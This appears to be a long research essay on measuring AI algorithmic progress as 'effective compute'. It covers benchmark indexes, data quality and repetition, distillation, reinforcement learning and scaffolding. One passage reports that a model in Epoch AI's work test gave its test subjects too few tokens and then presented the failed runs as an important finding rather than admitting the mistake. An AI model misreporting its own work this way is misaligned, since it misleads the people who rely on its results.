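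Broad indexes can even differ on whether a new model is better overall. Lee puts GPT-6 Astra four points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the ECI. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives both models 61 on its Intelligence Index but puts GPT-6 Astra two points ahead on a separate index for coding agents. Task-matched effective compute would therefore rise if a researcher used the ECI or the coding index, but not if they used the Intelligence Index.

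#### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The gaps can be wider on work that is harder to grade. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. It graded the output by the standards it uses for employees. A score is the share of those standards met, and 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task. The leaders, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, both averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

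The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented this as an important finding about the models instead of a mistake in the setup. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after seeing many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style. But it made basic charts well enough that Epoch AI removed that task from the test and now partly automates it.

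In the next round, in November, the two companies' newest models differed more on hand-graded work than on the ECI. Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on the ECI, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On the hand-graded work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

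If the two rounds are comparable, both companies' models gained several points on the index from one round to the next, but only Anthropic's improved on Epoch AI's work. That would be uneven progress, but the test is small, and a few tasks could account for much of the difference.

The 17-point gap also reflects the two models' profiles of ability, not a difference in efficiency gains. Calculating a gain would require each model's training compute and a curve showing how an older method's score on these tasks rises with compute. Without that curve, the gap could represent almost any ratio of effective compute. If tenfold more compute added 17 points, Fable 5.2 would have ten times GPT-6.2 Astra's effective compute on this work; if it added 34 points, the ratio would be about three. Either result could reflect a bigger training run or more suitable training data instead of a more efficient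 method.

#### Freelance projects

A similar gap appears on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video, audio and web design. Human evaluators decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. On the ECI, Epoch AI puts Fable 5 at 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, a difference well within the margin of error. The freelance result is listed under GPT-5.5, not GPT-5.5 Pro, so the different versions could explain some of the gap.

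| Models | Epoch Capabilities Index | Narrower or more practical test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 | 166 and 164 | Software engineering index: 164 and 167 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 | Roughly tied | Epoch AI's own work: 65% and 82% |
| GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 | 161.7 (Pro version) and 162.5 | Freelance projects: 6.3% and 15.8% |

Anthropic's model is ahead in the last column each time except October, when the two tied at 65%, which makes chance a less likely explanation. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on Kan and colleagues' benchmark, but they judged it bad at software engineering, which fits the same pattern. The ECI seems to leave out something that matters for practical work, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's models appear to differ in how much of it they have.

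### Estimates for separate fields

Some researchers have estimated efficiency gains directly for particular fields. Gundlach and colleagues cite two such estimates. Hernandez and Brown found a 44-fold total gain in image recognition, equivalent to about 1.7-fold a year, while Ho and colleagues found a gain of 2.7-fold a year in language modeling.

The difference may have little to do with images and language, because the two studies measured progress differently. The accuracy target can also matter more than the field. In Erdil and Besiroglu's study, the yearly gain in image recognition varied between accuracy targets by far more than this difference.

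Researchers could test this directly by measuring the gain the same way on every task. They could train models of several sizes with an older recipe, train another model with a newer recipe and a known amount of compute, and give all the models the same tasks. For each task, they could then find how much compute the older recipe needs to match the newer one. On some tasks, models trained with the older recipe might do no better than guessing at any size, so the gain on those tasks would have no finite value.

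### The case for nearly uniform progress

There are good reasons to think one number captures most of the progress. Benchmark scores are strongly correlated across models, and a single statistical factor explains much of their variance. The ECI relies on this to give each model a single capability score. Improvements to pretraining may also be fairly general, because a model that gets better at predicting text usually does so on many kinds of text, as Ivanov found for open-weight models.

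The common part of progress is also much larger than the differences between subjects. Epoch AI gives the original GPT-4, from March 2023, an ECI score of about 126, and GPT-6 Astra is some 40 points higher. GPT-6 Astra's scores in mathematics and software engineering are only 6 points apart. If ten points are worth a factor of ten, the overall rise corresponds to about 10,000-fold more effective compute, and the difference between subjects to about 4-fold. (This assumes that the subject indexes use the same scale as the main one.)

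The correlation is inflated, however, by how much the models in these datasets differ in overall ability. Epoch AI's data range from small models that score below 90 to recent ones above 150, and a model at the top will beat one at the bottom on nearly everything. Height and reading ability are strongly correlated among children aged 6 to 16, but height barely helps predict which of two 10-year-olds reads better. Similarly, a general factor can explain most of the variance across all models but little of the variance among the best ones.

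Benchmarks also overrepresent skills that are easy to grade. If progress has been slower on tasks that require judgment, adding more tests of mathematics and programming would strengthen the general factor without revealing the slower progress. Epoch AI's work tasks and the freelance projects are more informative because people grade them, but they are recent and cover few models, so they can't yet show how gains have differed over several years.

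Whether a nearly uniform gain can be treated as uniform depends on the purpose. A fourfold difference between subjects is small compared with a 10,000-fold rise over three and a half years, so someone forecasting several years ahead could reasonably ignore it if it stayed that size. It matters more to someone deciding whether a new model needs testing, because a fourfold rise in effective compute was once enough to trigger new tests at Anthropic. A model could pass that threshold in mathematics or programming before it did so on average across subjects.

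## Can gains from better data be counted as extra compute?

Researchers can count a gain from better data as extra compute when text is plentiful and the task and training budget are fixed. The size of the gain depends on both the task and the budget. When a developer runs short of text, the gain may not equal any finite amount of extra compute, because past some point more training on a small dataset stops helping.

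### How much algorithmic progress is really data?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the part of AI progress that growth in compute doesn't explain. He thinks much of it comes from better data, and that forecasters should track compute, algorithms and data separately. He also thinks that few purely algorithmic changes in recent years had a large effect, and that the main one was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which depends on having good problems.

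Millidge compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training setup but does far better on benchmarks. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 trained on large amounts of synthetic (machine-written) mathematics, code and exam-style questions. He also notes that Surge AI and Scale AI, which supply training data written or labeled by people, each had revenue of around a billion dollars a year, and he believes most of it came from AI laboratories. Much of this money goes to doctors, scientists and other experts who write questions and worked answers for the abilities that developers want to improve.

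This evidence is suggestive, but Millidge acknowledges that it is informal. Qwen3's datasets are larger than Llama 2's, so ordinary growth in training compute explains part of the difference, and companies' spending shows only what they expect to work. Epoch AI gives another reason to take his argument seriously. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so progress of 10-fold a year would make its methods about a million times as efficient, but the two models' designs don't look different enough to explain that. Still, Epoch AI isn't sure that data fills the gap, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data but still found very fast progress.

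Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction explains most of the historical gain without better data. This is consistent with Millidge's view because the reconstruction measures loss on a fixed kind of text, which better training data reduces only a little, while Millidge is talking about benchmarks, where well-chosen data can help a great deal.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example of how large the effect might be. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Nanochat, a recent open project, matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. The post guesses that the savings came from cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better learning algorithms (5), more efficient use of the chips (2.5) and better data (8). Data is the largest of the four, at about a third of the total on a logarithmic scale. However, the factors were chosen to multiply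 to 600, so the breakdown is only a plausible story about where the savings came from.

### Crossing old recipes with new data

As a direct test, Millidge proposed training old and new model designs on old and new datasets with the same compute. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published an experiment of this kind in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public model recipe (the architecture, optimizer and training settings) and a public dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The earliest dataset was OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest was UltraFineWeb, which contains text that a trained classifier selected as useful from much broader scrapes of the web.

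They trained combinations of the two at budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, using the same tokenizer, and looked for the best model size at each budget. They couldn't compare the results by loss, because a model is better at predicting text that resembles its training data, so any test text would have favored some of the datasets. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, did not use loss to compare mixtures of training text for the same reason. Patel and Han used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

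At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data gave a 12.0-fold compute-equivalent gain, and six years of better recipes gave 3.7-fold. Data therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. Patel and Han also trained all 49 combinations at about a third of that budget and fitted a simple equation:

score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the dataset

It explained 88% of the variance in scores, so a better dataset raised scores by roughly similar amounts whichever recipe they used.

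Multiplying the separate gains in compute overstates the combined gain by a factor of three. The separate gains, 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold, multiply to 44-fold. But when Patel and Han compared the 2025 recipe on 2025 data directly with the 2019 recipe on 2019 data, the gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. This is compatible with the 88% figure, because adding effects on a score is the same as multiplying gains in compute only if the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. The remaining 12% could also reflect interactions, along with noise from training each combination only once. Effective compute relies on multiplying gains, so the threefold discrepancy matters more for it than the good fit.

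The measured gain from better data depends heavily on the tests used. Models trained on the Pile scored worse than models trained on OpenWebText, even though the Pile is more varied. Its 22 sources include medical papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, which probably did little to help with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. On a benchmark of programming or law, switching from OpenWebText to the Pile might well have improved scores.

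### Filtering helps small models most

Patel and Han warn that their result may not hold for large models, and 10¹⁹ FLOP is a millionth of the compute in a run of 10²⁵. A small model has limited capacity, so junk in its training data displaces something useful. A large model may have room for both. Research on recipes also has benefits that an experiment at this scale can't detect. Much of it has gone into keeping large runs stable and within memory limits, which lets developers use more compute.

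*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) provides direct evidence that gains from filtering shrink with compute. It took small random samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and compared each unfiltered sample with filtered versions of it. The smallest sample had 670 million tokens. The strictest filter removed duplicates and low-quality pages from it, leaving 2.1%, or about 14 million tokens.

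For a model with 15 million parameters, four of the five filtered versions stayed ahead of the unfiltered text however long training went on. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text overtook all five after enough training, and it did so sooner in larger models. The compute-equivalent gain from a filter was thus above 1 at small budgets and below 1 at large ones. Sufficiently large models even benefited from added web pages whose words were in random order. (A page with "France" and "Paris" on it still suggests a connection between them.)

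Mohri and colleagues predict that training on the full Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens could start to outperform training on one standard filtered version at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 100,000 times the compute of a 10²⁵ FLOP run, so filters should be useful for a long time. But a twelvefold gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP could shrink considerably before filtering stops being worthwhile.

Filtered text does badly at large budgets partly because there is so little of it that the model has to repeat it many times. A model that trains for 10 billion tokens on a 14-million-token dataset sees every page about 700 times. With an unlimited supply of equally good pages, the filter might keep its advantage. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that training on a larger dataset of slightly worse text consistently beat repeating a narrow, high-quality selection.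 *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that one pass over unfiltered text beat 32 passes over strictly filtered text, although a moderate filter would probably have beaten both.

### What repeated text is worth

Repetition will matter more if compute keeps growing faster than the supply of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year web text grows by about 3%, while the compute developers use for pretraining grows fourfold.

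Muennighoff and colleagues measured the value of repeated text with more than 400 training runs, using models of up to 8.7 billion parameters. They assumed that a model learns a fixed share of what a token has to offer each time it sees it, so every further pass is worth a little less than the one before. If each pass loses a fraction δ of the previous one's value, the effective quantity of data is a geometric series:

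D′ = U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + …

Here U is the number of unique tokens, and D′ is the number of fresh tokens that would be equally useful. With R repetitions after the first pass, the series is approximately

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

The constant R\* equals (1 − δ)/δ. Its best fit was about 15.4, which means each pass was worth about 6% less than the one before. When R is much smaller than R\*, repeated text is almost as good as fresh text. As R grows, the exponential term approaches zero and D′ approaches U × (1 + R\*), or about 16.4 times the unique tokens.

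| Passes over the data | Value, in passes over fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| 100 | 16.4 |
| Any larger number | 16.4 |

Repeating training data a few times raises a model's loss only slightly compared with using new data. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a final loss 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion.

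Making the model larger doesn't get around the limit, because extra parameters also lose value when there is little to learn from. Muennighoff and colleagues treat them in the same way, with a constant of 5.3, and their fitted equation for loss is

L = 1.87 + 521/N′^0.35 + 1488/D′^0.35

N′ is the effective number of parameters. It starts from the number that best suits the unique data, about 0.051 parameters per token, and cannot exceed 6.3 times that number.

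Suppose a developer has 100 billion unique tokens and keeps increasing its compute budget. The equation predicts these results:

| Unique tokens | Parameters | Passes | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 5.1 billion | 1 | 3 × 10²¹ | 2.29 |
| 100 billion | 20 billion | 4 | 5 × 10²² | 2.14 |
| 100 billion | 82 billion | 16 | 8 × 10²³ | 2.07 |
| 100 billion | 510 billion | 100 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2.06 |
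| 2 trillion | 102 billion | 1 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.02 |

The model in the last row uses a twenty-fifth of the compute in the row above and reaches a lower loss. With the older dataset of 100 billion tokens, the predicted loss never falls below about 2.06, however much compute is used. No finite C′ therefore exists for that dataset, and the compute-equivalent gain from the larger one is undefined. A new training method that got twenty times as much out of every token would raise the same problem, because its gain in data would be 20 but its gain in compute would have no finite value.

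With these constants, training on any dataset with unlimited compute achieves about as much as a single well-balanced pass over ten times as much fresh text. The exact factor isn't reliable, because the larger models in the table are far larger than those tested. The general pattern arises because repeated text and excess parameters both lose their value.

Developers can also add a different kind of text. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of the language data with Python code without lowering the average score on 19 language tasks, in effect doubling the supply of data. Scores fell quickly when code made up more than half. The substitution rate would be different for a model meant to write code.

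### Plenty of compute and little text

The ceiling depends on the training method as well as the text. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens, using as much compute as helped. With the standard recipe, loss fell at first and then rose as they added passes over the text or parameters, because the models began to memorize the text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula doesn't allow for this rise, and they left most runs in which loss rose out of their fit. Their ceiling is therefore too optimistic for a developer who keeps adding passes or parameters with standard settings.

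Kim and colleagues then improved the results in two ways. They increased weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values that discourages memorization, to as much as 30 times the usual setting. They also trained several models independently and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling.

| Recipe | Best loss on 200 million tokens | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1 |
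| Stronger weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 |
| Stronger weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 |

The lower two losses are limits that Kim and colleagues extrapolated to infinitely large models or ensembles. But the argument doesn't depend on the extrapolation. An ensemble of five real models with 1.4 billion parameters each was 3.75 times as data-efficient as the standard recipe. Since the standard recipe can't reach that ensemble's loss with 200 million tokens, the improvement has no compute-equivalent gain. Kim and colleagues instead measured data efficiency by calculating how many tokens the standard recipe would need to match each result and dividing by the number they had. The figure of 5.17 means the recipe would need a little over a billion tokens.

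This measure stays finite where compute-equivalent gain does not, and a method can score well on one and badly on the other. Somebody with unlimited fresh text would have little reason to train five oversized models on 200 million tokens. The ensemble's compute-equivalent gain would probably be below 1, which makes it look wasteful, but it is an excellent method for somebody who has run out of text. Kim and colleagues found similar savings up to 1.6 billion tokens and expect them to persist beyond that, though current models train on trillions.

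Later research suggests that the value of a repeated token varies. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) found that data can be repeated more times with little loss of value when the training budget per parameter is larger, and that larger models should make fewer passes over a fixed dataset. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) points out that a small test run may use a high-quality source once while the full run repeats it many times, so the mixture of sources that performs best in the test can be the wrong one for the full run.

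The amount of text available can also change how good an algorithm appears. Mixture-of-experts models are several times as efficient as dense ones when text is plentiful, but *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* found that they overfit more when data repeats. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) used Muennighoff and colleagues' formula to compare ordinary next-token models with diffusion models, which learn to restore damaged text. The diffusion models performed better when data was scarce. A table of algorithmic gains measured with unlimited text could therefore rank methods in the wrong order for a developer with limited text.

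### Distillation and the teacher's compute

Distillation raises a different problem, because the size of the gain depends on which models' compute the researcher counts. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, trained a small language model to imitate a larger one, BERT. The small model had 40% fewer parameters and kept 97% of BERT's language understanding. According to Epoch AI, training it took about 3% of the compute used to train BERT.

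If BERT took 100 units of compute, the student took 3, which looks like a 33-fold gain. This is somewhat generous because the student didn't fully match its teacher. The larger problem is that the student couldn't have existed without those 100 units. Counting them brings the total to 103, so the process as a whole saved no training compute. If several students learn from one teacher, each can take a share of its cost:

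| How the researcher counts the teacher | Compute per student | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3 | 33 |
| In full, for one student | 103 | 0.97 |
| Shared among 10 students | 13 | 7.7 |
| Shared among 100 students | 4 | 25 |

Each row is reasonable for a different purpose. A company that already has a large model and wants a cheap version of it can ignore the compute it has already used. Someone estimating the compute needed to reach an ability for the first time has to include the teacher's training. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction, with separate recipes for developers who have a teacher and developers who must train one. It also reports that ordinary training overtakes distillation once the student has enough compute or data, so this gain depends on scale too.

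Epoch AI notes that researchers usually count only the student's compute in distillation, and that the definition of effective compute partly fails as a result. If the largest model ever trained used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation might reproduce its abilities with 3 × 10²³ FLOP. But distilling with 10²⁵ FLOP wouldn't produce a model equivalent to one trained normally with 33 times as much compute, because no teacher that capable exists. Multiplying the largest training budget by the student's 33-fold gain therefore gives an effective compute that nobody can achieve.

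Synthetic data from a stronger model involves the same uncounted compute, plus the compute that the stronger model uses to write it. But some synthetic data is made without a larger model. Kim and colleagues had a model with 300 million parameters generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original data. The new model performed better than the one that generated the text. AlphaGo Zero, a more famous case, learned Go from games against itself. Its algorithm generated its training data, so there is no natural way to divide its success between algorithm and data.

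### Multipliers with conditions attached

A defender of effective compute can accept all this and still quote multipliers for data, if each is stated for a particular task, training budget and supply of text. This is a fair reply, since the Transformer's gain over the LSTM also needs a stated scale and still counts as a gain. A developer choosing between a licensed dataset and more chips already knows its budget, how much text it has and what it wants the model to do. For that decision, it is meaningful and useful to say that the dataset is worth as much as tripling the developer's compute.

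Patel and Han's 12.0-fold gain is a multiplier of this sort, and it may not hold at other compute budgets. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, a model that trains on 20 tokens per parameter reads about 6 billion tokens, which is less than the 9 billion in OpenWebText. At 10²¹ FLOP it would have to read the dataset six times, and at 10²³ FLOP more than sixty times. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, no model trained on OpenWebText could match one trained with more than about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP on enough fresh text of equal quality. As budgets grow, OpenWebText's limited size would therefore raise the measured gain from newer datasets without limit, while larger models' tolerance of poor text would lower it. The experiment can't show which effect is stronger at the scale of current frontier models.

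Measuring data and compute separately would avoid some of this trouble. Ho and colleagues' equation already has a term for effective data, and Epoch AI's *revisiting algorithmic progress* separates methods that make better use of compute from those that make better use of data. In image classification, it attributes more than three-quarters of algorithmic progress to better use of compute. Effective compute combines the two measures at a fixed exchange rate, which works only while a developer can get more text whenever it gets more compute. If compute grew fourfold a year for five years, it would increase about a thousandfold. Balanced training would then need roughly 32 times as much text, but the web, growing 3% a year, would be only 16% larger.

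## Can reinforcement learning and scaffolding be counted as extra compute?

Researchers can express a gain from reinforcement learning or scaffolding as an equivalent amount of extra compute for one task and one base model, but the figure often doesn't hold for other tasks and models. Reinforcement learning is harder to convert because it uses a lot of compute itself, and the benefit of adding more compute changes as training goes on.

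### How the conversion works

Davidson and colleagues sorted post-training enhancements into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Their estimate for process supervision illustrates the calculation. A language model writes many solutions to a mathematics problem, a second model, the verifier, scores them, and the system submits the highest-scoring one. Process supervision trains the verifier on human judgments of every step, whereas developers had previously trained verifiers on whether each final answer was right.

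1. With the older verifier, the system solved 52% of the problems. Process supervision added about 8 percentage points.
2. A base model pretrained with roughly 200 times as much compute solved 72% with the older verifier, which is 20 points more.
3. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, 8 points are worth 200^(8/20), or about 8 times as much compute.

The line in the last step runs through only two points. If the larger model had solved 68%, the same improvement would have counted as a 14-fold gain. The calculation also leaves out labor. The extra training took about 0.001% of the compute used for pretraining, but people had to label 800,000 steps, which would take over a thousand hours even at five seconds each.

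Many of the other estimates are lower bounds, like the one for Toolformer. For example, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier outscored a 175-billion-parameter model without one. The larger model had used 26 times as much training compute, so adding the verifier was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 26-fold.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer, relative to before |
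|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | About 2 to over 26 | None | 5 to 50 |
| Toolformer's tools | 1 to over 20 | 0.1% | 1 |
| LATS, a scaffold that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on short programming problems | None | 80 |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | Over 26 in mathematics | 0.05% | 200 |
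| Process supervision | 8 in mathematics | 0.001% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | 1 |
| InstructGPT's training on human instructions and preferences | 1 to over 3,900 | 0.3% | 1 |

Most of the gains were above 5 and many were above 20, while the one-time compute required was typically less than 1% of that used in training. These figures come from older models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. They probably overstate the techniques' benefits, since researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their own method does well.

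### One task and one base model

Toolformer's gain was a factor of more than 20 on some benchmarks, more than 7 in question answering, and only about 1 in translation, even though one of its tools was a translation system.

The differences can be much larger than that. Davidson and colleagues fitted lines to the scores of Minerva, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on scientific papers. On MATH, a set of hard competition problems, fine-tuning gave a 1,700-fold gain. Majority voting, which submits the most common of many answers, multiplied this by about 700, to 1.2 million. On GSM8k, a set of easier word problems, majority voting only raised the gain from 5-fold to 6-fold. They found some of these figures implausibly high and suspected that a straight line was the wrong model. A gain can also be huge only because extra pretraining does little to improve scores on that test.

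The base model matters as much as the task. With PaLM, prompting for step-by-step reasoning gave gains of more than 9 on several benchmarks and more than 67 on a letter puzzle. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with a different family of models, they got gains between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. These tests were less mathematical, and the largest PaLM model had trained on too little data for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was and so inflated PaLM's gains. The eighth benchmark gave 0.05, which is meaningless because the larger model scored worse than the smaller one without step-by-step prompting. Step-by-step reasoning raised the larger model's score on that benchmark by more than ten points.

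Some enhancements help only models that are capable enough to use them. Small versions of Toolformer had trouble learning to use tools, and solved examples in a prompt did little for the smaller versions of GPT-3. A scaffold that returns error messages to a model is useless if the model can't work out what went wrong.

At the other extreme, a scaffold may let a model do something that no plain model can do, such as run a chemistry experiment through laboratory equipment. Davidson and colleagues gave no compute-equivalent gain in many of these cases. They suggested comparing one scaffold with another instead, and tried this with LATS and an earlier scaffold, ReAct, which scored 39 points lower than LATS on a question-answering test. Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, with about ten times the training compute, had added 15 points, so they estimated the gain as 10^(39/15), or about 400. This estimate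 again depends on a line through two points.

Success on a short test may not be a good guide to performance on longer work. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) judged that scaffolding had so far brought extremely small gains in general-purpose autonomous software engineering, although LATS had a gain of more than 10 on short programming problems.

### Counting the same gain twice

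Suppose a plain model solves 60 of 100 mathematics problems. A calculator would correct 20 of its mistakes. Majority voting would correct 15, but 12 of these are arithmetic slips that the calculator also corrects, so the two together would correct 23. If every ten more correct answers are equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, the calculator is equivalent to 100 times as much compute and voting to about 32 times. Multiplying these gains gives about 3,200, but using both methods together is equivalent to only about 200 times as much compute.

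Davidson and colleagues expected overlap of this kind but had too little data to measure it. One of their cases hints at it. The developers of AlphaCode, a system for solving programming problems, added six techniques in turn to a billion-parameter model. The share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2% overall, but it fell slightly at three of the six steps. Some of those falls may be noise. The six techniques together had a gain of only about 6, smaller than the gains from many single enhancements in the table.

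InstructGPT's gain of more than 3,900-fold comes from multiplying two gains. Fine-tuning on demonstrations helped more than a 30-fold increase in model size, and reinforcement learning from human preferences helped more than a further 130-fold increase. Both figures are based on which answers people preferred, and the reinforcement learning trained the model to produce answers people prefer. Most other language benchmarks showed little or no gain.

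The risk of double counting grows as developers build old enhancements into new models. Reasoning models work step by step without a special prompt, so multiplying the gain from step-by-step prompting by the gain from reasoning training would count much of the same improvement twice. Forecasters also double count if they take a yearly rate of progress based on benchmark scores, which already reflect post-training, and multiply it by a separate factor for post-training.

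Redwood Research avoids this by making one estimate for everything. It starts from the 3-fold yearly gain at fixed loss and guesses that progress on useful tasks was about 4.5-fold a year once reinforcement learning, scaffolding and other improvements are included. Redwood says this figure comes from eyeballing recent progress and that a different mix of benchmarks would change it considerably.

### Measuring the compute used in reinforcement learning

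A prompt uses no training compute, but reinforcement learning can use a great deal, because the model makes many attempts at each problem. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six more. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 has 37 billion active parameters, and Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that R1 generated about 2 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning. The total is therefore 8 × 37 billion × 2 trillion, or about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's estimate and is about 20% of the compute used to pretrain the base model.

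*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* gives a much lower share, 3.75%, for the closely related R1-Zero, based on 100,000 hours of chip time. Measuring chip time instead of FLOP doesn't explain the gap. Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 5% to 20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% in pretraining, so reinforcement learning should account for a larger share of chip time than of FLOP.

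The choice of unit also affects which improvements count. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* measures compute in chip-hours and finds a large efficiency gain from a method that leaves chips idle less often. Counting operations instead would remove most of that gain. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts FLOP for this reason. Researchers must also decide whether to include the compute used to score attempts. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) includes it.

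Reinforcement learning needs tasks for models to practice on, and part of its cost is paying people to build them. Redwood Research argues that this spending is not a multiplier on training compute. A company can keep accumulating tasks by spending money, much as it accumulates chips.

### Curves that level off

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* describes how the share of problems solved, R, rises with reinforcement-learning compute, C:

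R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share solved at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible improvement, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. B was about 2 for the best recipe in the study, so raising compute from a tenth of C_mid to C_mid takes the model from 1% to 50% of the possible improvement. Another tenfold increase takes it to 99%.

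Researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. But the curve's ceiling depends on the recipe and the base model. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, and longer answers also raised it. A larger mixture-of-experts model used a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute and outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* points out that researchers fit these curves for a particular starting model, so the curves are very far from the general power laws of pretraining.

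Shen and colleagues connected the two stages by training small models to play chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Most runs stopped well short of a ceiling, so a straight line was enough:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, and f(L) is the expected score at a reference amount of reinforcement-learning compute, C_ref. The slope, g, depends on the number of parameters, N, and especially on the number of pretraining tokens, T. Models pretrained on more games improved faster during reinforcement learning. A billion-parameter language model showed the same pattern in mathematics.

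In this equation, pretraining changes both the starting level and the benefit of further reinforcement learning. To combine the two stages into effective compute, a forecaster would need each to contribute a separate factor that could be multiplied by the other. The best share of the budget for reinforcement learning also changed, rising from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter chess model as the total budget grew.

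### No fixed rate of exchange with pretraining

The exchange rate can depend on how many attempts the model gets, even when the model and the problems stay the same. Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning substantially improved the chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt. For the larger models, reinforcement learning barely changed the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts, and more pretraining was often a better use of compute.

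*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that after reinforcement learning, models often did better than the base model in a single attempt but worse when given 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. In those cases, the compute-equivalent gain was above 1 when measured on a single attempt and below 1 when measured on 1,024. However, on a planning task that the base model rarely solved, one model improved on both measures.

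Cheng and colleagues also trained two base models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both became better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Extra pretraining usually helps on all kinds of tasks, so an amount of pretraining compute is a poor measure of such uneven changes.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates a rough exchange rate between reinforcement-learning compute and pretraining compute. OpenAI's charts for its reasoning models suggest that a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement-learning compute improves performance about as much as a 100-fold increase in thinking when the model is used. Combining this with older estimates for pretraining, Ord concluded that a millionfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute is worth about a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute. At that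 rate, a tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute is worth about a 2.2-fold increase in pretraining compute.

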